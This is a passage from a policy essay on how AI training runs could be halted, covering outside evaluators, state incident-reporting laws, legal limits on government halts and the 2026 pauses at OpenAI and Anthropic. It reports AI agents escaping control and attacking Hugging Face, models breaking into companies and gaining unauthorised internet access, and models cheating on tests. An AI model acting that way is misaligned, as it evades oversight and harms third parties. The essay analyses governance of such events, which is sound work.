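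Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it, although a group of evaluators has argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer. The arrangement with METR looks better. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing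 the biological and chemical part of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. They can see some of the resources that its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms vary a good deal:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developer. OpenAI chooses which staff they speak to. It can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
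- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower job than the one it had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi judges that these are credible partners doing valuable work, but on terms that fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also call the terms a retreat. Mother Jones is similarly critical, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI says it is balancing deep access with security and confidentiality. The concern is legitimate, because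 the same document can reveal both a model's risks and a trade secret, but it is a better reason for redactions than for hand-picking the interviewees.

None of these evaluators can order a halt. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders can look, warn and publish, but the company decides. Publication still has some influence when customers, investors and legislators read the reports, but this takes months, and a training run may be finished by then. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a contract could later give an outsider the power to order a stop. Safety cases offer a modest way to do that. A developer could agree that a run won't pass its next review while an embedded evaluator has a serious objection that nobody has answered. The evaluator wouldn't need to run the company or prove danger, only to show a gap in the case for safety.

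### Incident reports and what follows from them

Evaluators work by agreement with developers, but the law can require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the National Law Review, these incidents are unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

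The recipients of these reports have limited power to act on them. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, for up to $1 million per violation, and New York's attorney general will have a similar power. But Perez finds that state AI laws create duties to report, assess or disclose without giving anyone the power to interrupt a system. Under SB 53, an emergency office that received an alarming report could not order the developer to stop.

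The definition is also too narrow for the incident that most alarmed people in 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A law that requires reports only after death or injury will leave out many of the near misses from which safety engineers learn most. OpenAI now wants the law to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would help with a related gap in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework's risk processes apply to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally.

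California has meanwhile fallen back on general law. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, and asked the court to order changes to its practices. As under the first of the two arrangements, the state has to prove its claims while the company carries on working. Some of its evidence came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. No court has ruled yet. Rivals that have disclosed less may conclude that disclosure increases the risk of being sued. A duty to report near misses, with penalties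 for not reporting, would at least make it risky to hide them as well.

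## Legal limits on interfering with AI developers

California can sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack because the attack has already happened. A government that wants to stop a training run before anything goes wrong may face laws that protect the developer. Some of these laws let a developer ask a judge to cancel a halt, while others are little more than statements of policy.

### Executive Order 14,409

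Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a voluntary scheme for AI models with advanced hacking abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

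Section 3(c) provides that nothing in "this section" should be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This only prevents officials from treating section 3 as the source of a licensing power, so Tech Policy Press overstates the clause when it describes it as explicitly forbidding such requirements. If another statute gives an agency power over AI models, section 5(a) leaves that power intact.

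Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer therefore couldn't defeat a halt by citing section 3(c), and officials wouldn't have to prove anything to override that section. The President can also replace the order at any time. The order gives developers political protection, because officials who want a licensing scheme know that the White House opposes one. The Commerce Department issued its export-control directive against Anthropic's models later the same month.

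### The right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any state restriction on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computing resources include hardware, software and machine learning. ALEC, an organisation that writes model bills for state legislators, says this shifts the burden of proof from the citizen to the government.

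The test closely resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. If Montana ordered a developer to stop a training run, it would have to show that the halt served an interest of the highest order and that no less restrictive measure would work. The Act gives four examples of such interests:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
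- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people from harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centres

The list isn't exhaustive, and a court would almost certainly add catastrophe prevention to it. Montana would find it harder to show that a halt was necessary. If tests left the danger unclear, the developer could argue that isolating and monitoring the model would be enough. The state could reply that a short halt was the least restrictive way to find out how dangerous the model was. The Act doesn't specify how much evidence makes a restriction "demonstrably" necessary, so a judge would have to choose the standard of proof.

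The protection also covers only "lawful purposes". Read literally, this limit would let the state avoid the test by first outlawing a kind of training. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the Act with almost no effect.

The Act itself imposes only one safety duty, which is that anyone who uses AI to help control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy, though only after putting the system into service. The enacted text does not require a shutdown mechanism, although the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), which supports these laws, says that Montana requires one. Legislators seem to have replaced that requirement with the duty to write a policy.

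Other states have been slow to follow. New Hampshire's House passed a similar bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the docket for the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). It didn't become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio committee approved an amended bill in June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), and legislators introduced another in South Carolina. Some New Hampshire legislators also want to put the right in the state constitution, which would protect developers better because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute.

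None of these laws would stop a federal halt, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. Montana's law also applies only to state and local government there, and few frontier developers are likely to need protection from either.

### Is a training run speech?

If stopping an AI model counted as restricting speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution would protect developers far more than Montana's Act does, because it binds every level of American government. The protection would be strongest against prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it reaches anyone. Courts presume that these are unconstitutional, so the government bears a heavy burden of proof.

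In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't met its burden of justifying a ban on publication. But in 1979, a federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, an American magazine, not to publish an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

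Developers who argue that code is speech often rely on *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people can read. American export rules treated encryption software much like a weapon, so he needed a licence to put the code online. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled for him 2–1. It held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no guarantee of a quick decision or prompt court review.

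*Bernstein* is weaker support than it seems. The judges said they weren't treating all software as speech. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Other appeals courts have since accepted that code can be speech. But in 2001, one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

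The argument for AI developers depends on what the government wants to stop.

| Activity | Best argument that it is speech | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a paper on training methods | A paper communicates ideas directly | Hardly any, unless the paper would cause grave and immediate harm |
| Publishing source code | Programmers read code and learn from it | Code also makes machines do things |
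| Publishing a model's weights | Researchers study, discuss and modify them | Nobody can read billions of numbers as prose, and the weights work as a machine |
| Selling access to a model | Users have a right to receive information | The answers may not be anyone's speech |
| Training a model | A developer selects material to create something that communicates | Training tells nobody anything |

Courts haven't settled most of these questions. At an early stage of a lawsuit in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

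The best case for protecting training is that governments can silence people by cutting off what they need to speak. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few large newspapers. A compute threshold would also single out a few companies. The comparison works if officials choose the threshold because they dislike the output of those companies' models, but much less well if they choose it to catch models that might break into computers or help someone make a weapon.

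A court would probably treat a safety halt on training as a rule about conduct that incidentally affects speech. The government would then have to show that the halt served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricted no more speech than necessary. This is much easier than justifying a prior restraint. If officials halted a run because they expected the model to criticise the government, strict scrutiny would apply and the halt would almost certainly fail.

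A ban on publishing weights is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a halt on training, because publication communicates something to other researchers. But a licensing rule with clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge would avoid the faults the *Bernstein* panel found. The government would still need good evidence of danger. A test showing that the weights would help users commit mass murder should be enough, but a general worry about powerful models probably wouldn't be.

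### A blanket halt in court

Developers could also challenge a halt without claiming that it restricts speech, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets American judges set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A dispute over offshore drilling shows how judges apply this standard when the government stops a whole industry after one company's accident.

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and causing an enormous oil spill. On 28 May, Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, ordered a six-month halt to drilling new deepwater wells, which stopped 33 rigs that already had permits. Federal law allowed him to suspend drilling if it threatened "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm", so the dispute over the order was mainly about whether he had used that power rationally.

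Hornbeck, which ran supply ships for the drillers, sued on 7 June, and other businesses that served the rigs soon joined. On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana temporarily barred the government from enforcing the halt. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), he found several gaps between the evidence and the order:

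- Salazar's report discussed the difficulty of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the halt applied below 500 feet.
- The report recommended safety measures without saying how long they would take, so it gave no reason for choosing six months.
- It didn't consider the safety records of the other rigs, most of which had passed inspections after the explosion.
- Nothing showed that Salazar had considered narrower measures, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules.

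The report also gave the false impression that its outside experts supported the halt. Eight of them publicly objected. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, quotes their view that the halt "will not measurably reduce risk further" and might do more lasting economic damage than the spill. Feldman objected to treating every rig as dangerous because one had failed.

The companies had the burden of persuasion because they were asking for the injunction. They met it by showing that they would probably win at trial and would lose contracts in the meantime. Feldman didn't decide that drilling was safe, and he accepted that a halt based on a rational reading of the evidence could be justified despite that kind of economic harm.

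The government appealed and asked to enforce the halt in the meantime. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit refused on 8 July. Four days later, Salazar cancelled the order and issued a new one, with 22 pages of reasons instead of one. The new order defined the affected rigs by equipment instead of depth. In a September order, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana noted that the new halt covered exactly the same rigs and ended on the same date, 30 November. Feldman refused to dismiss the original lawsuit but took no position on whether the second halt was lawful.

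On 29 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010) because there was no longer any point in reviewing an injunction against a cancelled order. One judge dissented, arguing that the court had avoided its duty to decide whether the first halt was arbitrary. Salazar lifted the second halt in October. Feldman later held Salazar's department in contempt, as the Environmental Law Reporter records, but the appeals court reversed that finding.

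### What a training pause would have to justify

Suppose that after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a federal agency had ordered every American developer to stop training runs above $10^{26}$ operations for six months. Even if a statute gave the agency this power, Feldman's reasoning suggests that it would have to explain:

1. why an escape by OpenAI's agents showed that other companies' training was dangerous
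2. why it chose $10^{26}$ operations, when compute is only a rough guide to danger
3. what developers or officials would do in six months that they couldn't do in two
4. why it couldn't stop only the companies whose safeguards had failed, or require all of them to isolate their training from the internet

The agency would have better evidence on the first point than Salazar did. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in other companies' models too, which suggests a problem across the industry. The fourth point would be harder. A company with good containment could argue, as the owners of inspected rigs might have done, that the agency should judge it on its own record. The agency could answer that a company-by-company halt would let the others get ahead. It would need to give that reason in its decision, because courts generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, not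 by those its lawyers add later.

*Hornbeck* doesn't mean that a blanket pause is unlawful. Feldman's ruling was preliminary, and no higher court decided whether he was right. Officials had the new halt in place within three weeks of his injunction, so the companies gained little time. This kind of review mainly requires officials to connect a halt to the evidence. They don't have to prove that a run is more likely than not to cause a disaster, so the review is compatible with a low standard of proof when a catastrophe is possible.

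This limit doesn't always apply. Congress isn't an agency, so it could pass a law pausing all large training runs, subject only to the Constitution. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary form of review that Hornbeck used.

### Proportionality in the European Union

European companies can challenge a halt as disproportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business, and any limit on that freedom must be proportionate. Judges usually ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim and can help achieve it, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the burdens are excessive compared with the benefits.

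Under this test, judges weigh the halt itself as well as the reasons for it, so it sounds stricter than the American test. But in practice, EU courts give legislators a lot of room on complicated scientific questions. When drug companies and others challenged a ban on hormones in livestock, the EU's top court said in 1990 that it would strike down such a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate".

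A later case is closer to the dispute over AI. In 1998, the EU banned several antibiotics used to make farm animals grow faster, fearing that bacteria would become resistant and infect people. Pfizer, which made one of them, pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. A European court upheld the ban in 2002. It held that officials may act before they have full proof, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They need a proper scientific assessment, and if they depart from their experts' advice, they must give reasons of comparable scientific weight.

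Judges applying this approach to a training pause would probably accept preventing a catastrophe as a legitimate aim. They would examine more closely whether the pause could work. If developers could move the same run to another country, a European pause might burden them without reducing the risk. A pause that ended when a developer fixed a specific fault would be easier to defend than one with no clear end, because it would restrict the developer only for as long as the danger lasted.

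### Can states act at all?

In the United States, a developer might also argue federal preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. If the argument succeeded, the state could not regulate the developer's models, even with perfect evidence that they were dangerous. Preemption therefore differs from a burden of proof, which a state could meet with enough evidence. The court would have to decide what Congress had meant to displace.

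Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order supporting federal preemption. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) treats that order as the background to the June order. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade Congress to pass a statute, rely on a valid federal rule, or challenge state laws in court.

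The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department has already joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily displace some state laws. The draft has no legal force, so it doesn't prevent California from enforcing SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act from taking effect in January 2027.

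If Congress passes such a law, its wording will determine how much protection developers get. A statute that displaced only laws written specifically for AI might override SB 53 but leave California free to sue OpenAI for creating a public nuisance. A broader statute could block that lawsuit too. Developers would have good reason to prefer a single set of federal rules to fifty sets of state rules. But if Congress displaced state safety laws without giving a federal agency comparable powers, it would protect developers from state intervention even where the evidence of danger was strong.

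## How developers halt their own work

Developers themselves, not regulators or judges, ordered most of the halts of 2026, usually with a safety framework in place. In these documents, a company sets out which capabilities would worry it and what it will do if a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, eleven other companies have followed.

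A company can stop its own training run on a hunch, without having to prove anything. A safety framework therefore matters only if it can make the company stop a run it would rather continue.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy tied levels of safeguards to what a model could do. If a model was about to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop work on it. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It was supposed to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors were doing.

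Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demand for a strong argument that a highly capable model is safe is now on the industry list, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following that list unilaterally.

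Anthropic reasons that the overall danger depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now promises to act in three situations, which depend on its competitors.

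| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed until it does |
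| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak or unknown protections. That is probably the normal situation, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. The delay it promises when it is ahead can end because a rival has caught up, even if Anthropic's model is no safer than before.

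The definition of "highly capable" also leaves a lot to judgment. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automated research plausibly explains much of the change, and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate.

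Anthropic may be close to its threshold. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds METR's estimate that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing AI research. These estimates don't prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because its policy compares progress in overall capabilities with the fastest extended progress of the past. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold, and it revised the definition in July. Under the revision, AI's contribution doesn't count, however large, if it only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down.

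An Anthropic insider who takes significant responsibility for the February change defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic let people think it had committed to pausing even if others did not.

That is a reasonable defence against the charge of breaking a binding promise, but not against the stronger criticism that a pledge to pause is most useful when rivals are racing, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. The new policy leaves Anthropic free to continue in that situation. Amodei says the company would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that he sees no explanation of how Anthropic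 would find this out and then stop.

### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, has a more definite rule about pausing than most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

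OpenAI's framework has an exception for competition too. Fortune (2025) reports that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each keep going because of the other, without either breaking its own rules. Conditional promises can work when developers can see each other holding back, as in the assurance game. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

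Google DeepMind focuses on release. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level". Once a model reaches that level, the company must withhold general release until an internal governance body accepts a safety case. The company applies the same review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Its first framework, from 2024, listed pausing development as one of several options if protections weren't ready.

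A review before release wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar episodes at Anthropic, Meta and Google. In the Google episode, Gemini models broke into three companies during a test in May 2026.

### Who can stop the work

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body Anthropic set up to help choose its directors.

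The procedure is stricter when Anthropic justifies a risky decision by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major part, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also compare itself with its competitors and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This is the best feature of the new policy because, when competition is most likely to distort the company's judgment, it brings in people who don't run the company day to day. But the chief executive and the officer help decide how much weight the argument carries, so they have some influence over whether the extra approval is needed.

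Employees have a smaller role. At least 200 of them must see each risk report in full. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and they can take a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. These measures don't let an employee stop a run, but they make it harder to hide one.

At OpenAI, the board can reverse the leadership's decisions about safeguards. In October 2025, OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release. This commitment is firmer than an ordinary company policy because the attorneys general can take OpenAI to court over it, but they can't order a halt themselves.

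Outsiders have few other ways to enforce a framework. Each year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. SB 53's fines cover the framework that a developer publishes under that law, and Anthropic wrote one separate from its voluntary policy. Zvi takes this as a sign that Anthropic will write one version for the law and another "for real". Breaking a promise found only in the voluntary policy would probably damage Anthropic's reputation and little else.

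Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, shareholders who own enough stock can sue if the directors fail to do this, but judges give directors so much discretion that a lawsuit would be unlikely to stop a training run.

### What the companies have stopped

| Halt | Reason | What stopped | What continued | Length and restart |
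|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | Other research | Staff restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each task |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The attack, and signs that the Astra model might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, the largest planned run, and many Astra tasks | Smaller training runs and evaluations, and Astra work that met new security rules | Two weeks for the training of models meant for release; the largest run began on 28 August |
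| OpenAI, September 2026 | Another model gained unauthorised internet access | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | Work on weaker models | Less than three weeks; training resumed without access to the live internet |
| OpenAI, 28 September 2026 | Researchers' worries about unauthorised behaviour by GPT-6.1 Astra | That model's release | Service for earlier models | Open-ended |
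| Anthropic, announced 30 November 2026 | A higher standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model, and general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research, and service for existing models | At least six weeks for pretraining; releases wait for better detection of misuse |

OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that before July it had mainly monitored internal use and frontier reinforcement learning, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. That was a reason for a broad initial halt, because OpenAI couldn't rule out trouble in unmonitored runs. It could then restart each kind of work once the controls around it were good enough. This is a sensible way to limit the harm from a wrongful halt, although OpenAI alone judged whether the controls were good enough.

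The cancelled rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that staff can influence a release. According to KTVU, OpenAI acted on concerns its researchers had raised, and said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The researchers had no power to order the halt, but they had direct knowledge of the model that most outsiders lacked.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public. Freedom Bunker reports that the company judged it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that some outsiders gained access on the first day anyway. About two months later, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Withholding a release gives a developer time to add safeguards, but it only works if the developer can keep unauthorised users out.

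Published accounts leave it unclear when Anthropic's latest delay began. In the passage of his essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic "recently" decided to require a higher standard, a decision that became public on 30 November. But Freedom Bunker reports that in late October Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, describing it as protection against theft of the model's weights. If this was the same delay, as seems likely, Anthropic told investors about it a month before Amodei presented it as part of a wider case for pacing.

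Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has used the delay to move dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed over 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Some critics think Anthropic missed its schedule and called the result restraint. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have been ready in November, but if it had only been running late, it would have had little reason to take so many people off the late work.

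The pause on releases cost less than it might seem to. Anthropic had launched its most powerful models yet, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so it announced the pause three weeks after its newest products came out. (Mythos 5.2 went only to vetted organisations.)

Anthropic has also started a much shorter, recurring pause. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Safety research is exempt. The wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. This is consistent if he thinks a longer wait would let rivals take the lead, but Anthropic is still doing much less on its own than he thinks safety requires.

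### Astra and the Critical threshold

The clearest test of any framework came when OpenAI's Astra approached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Under a strict reading of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI should then have stopped development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

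On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra tasks would stay paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Other Astra training and evaluation already met the new requirements and continued. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, not only in training and evaluation. On 1 September it formally classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began to release the model to selected customers, with limits on its hacking abilities.

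OpenAI can argue that it never broke the rule. Until September it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and by then it had defined stricter safeguards. It also deserves some credit for acting on a suspicion, because waiting for proof could have left a dangerous model in poorly protected systems for another few weeks.

Under this argument, the halt rule would almost never apply. A company could work on its safeguards while the tests remained inconclusive, declare the model Critical only when the safeguards were written down, and never have to halt. There is no evidence that OpenAI timed its finding this way, but its framework wouldn't have prevented it.

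The word "specified" is another weakness, because a company can specify a safeguard that doesn't work. The framework separately requires safeguards during development, but this gives limited protection because OpenAI judges them itself. Later in September, another model gained unauthorised internet access despite controls OpenAI had tightened in August. A better rule would require a halt as soon as a company can't rule out the Critical level, and would end the halt only after people had tried and failed to defeat the safeguards.

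### The price of stopping

Stopping work costs developers money and shrinks their lead over competitors. OpenAI says its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Amodei also writes of costly delays. An American company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week pause. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei has also claimed that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models.

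A developer that pauses its work faces competitors that keep releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Chinese companies published the weights of new flagship models almost every month of 2026, and some cost customers as little as a thirtieth of the price of American models. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases was essential to staying at the frontier. A chief executive who halted training for a year would have to explain to those investors why the company had abandoned that plan.

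Developers also have commercial reasons to stop. Stolen weights would give a competitor the product of an enormous investment, so much of Anthropic's security work would make sense even for a company that cared only about profit. Escaped agents can lead to lawsuits, as they did for OpenAI, and customers may not want to connect their systems to a model that attacks other people's. Amodei adds that a reputation for care helps with hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies usually then become more interested in that practice.

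Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the November delay was announced, according to WPXI. That is only one day's trading in a volatile stock. Scripps News reports that the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on its first day on the market to around $1.3 trillion, so the rise may have had other causes. Still, it is some evidence that investors won't always force a company to carry on.

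These incentives favour short halts with a practical purpose, such as securing weights or fixing a leaky test environment. They do much less to encourage a long halt over a danger that customers can't see and a rival is willing to ignore. If Anthropic postponed the run again in January, that would be better evidence of restraint than the first delay, because it would use up more of the company's lead and the most obvious security work would already be done.

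## Pauses agreed between companies or between states

A company that postpones a training run gives up less of its lead if its rivals postpone theirs too. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to join a public, verifiable pause of at least six months in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed the letter, according to Nautilus. If the labs didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

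Companies other than OpenAI couldn't tell which of their training runs would exceed the threshold, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4 and there was no agreed measure of how powerful a model was. Companies with weaker models could also have spent the six months catching up without breaking the pause.

No major lab paused, and no government ordered a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company within months. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary promises to the White House about testing and security, but the promises didn't limit what the companies could train.

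Amodei now writes that a slowdown "made little sense back then", because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of better models from the weak ones of 2023. That is a fair objection to the timing, but the signatories had also asked labs to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Such rules would have been useful before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

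In October 2025, the same institute published a much shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The ban has no end date, and scientific agreement alone wouldn't be enough to lift it. The statement doesn't say whose support counts, which would matter if most Americans wanted to go ahead but most of the world objected.

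The July 2026 letter from AI company employees asked only that the US government back international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*. Someone can want the means to slow down without wanting to slow down yet, which helps explain how Amodei could sign the letter and still reject a pause. The signatures therefore don't commit any company to stopping anything.

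### How companies could stop together

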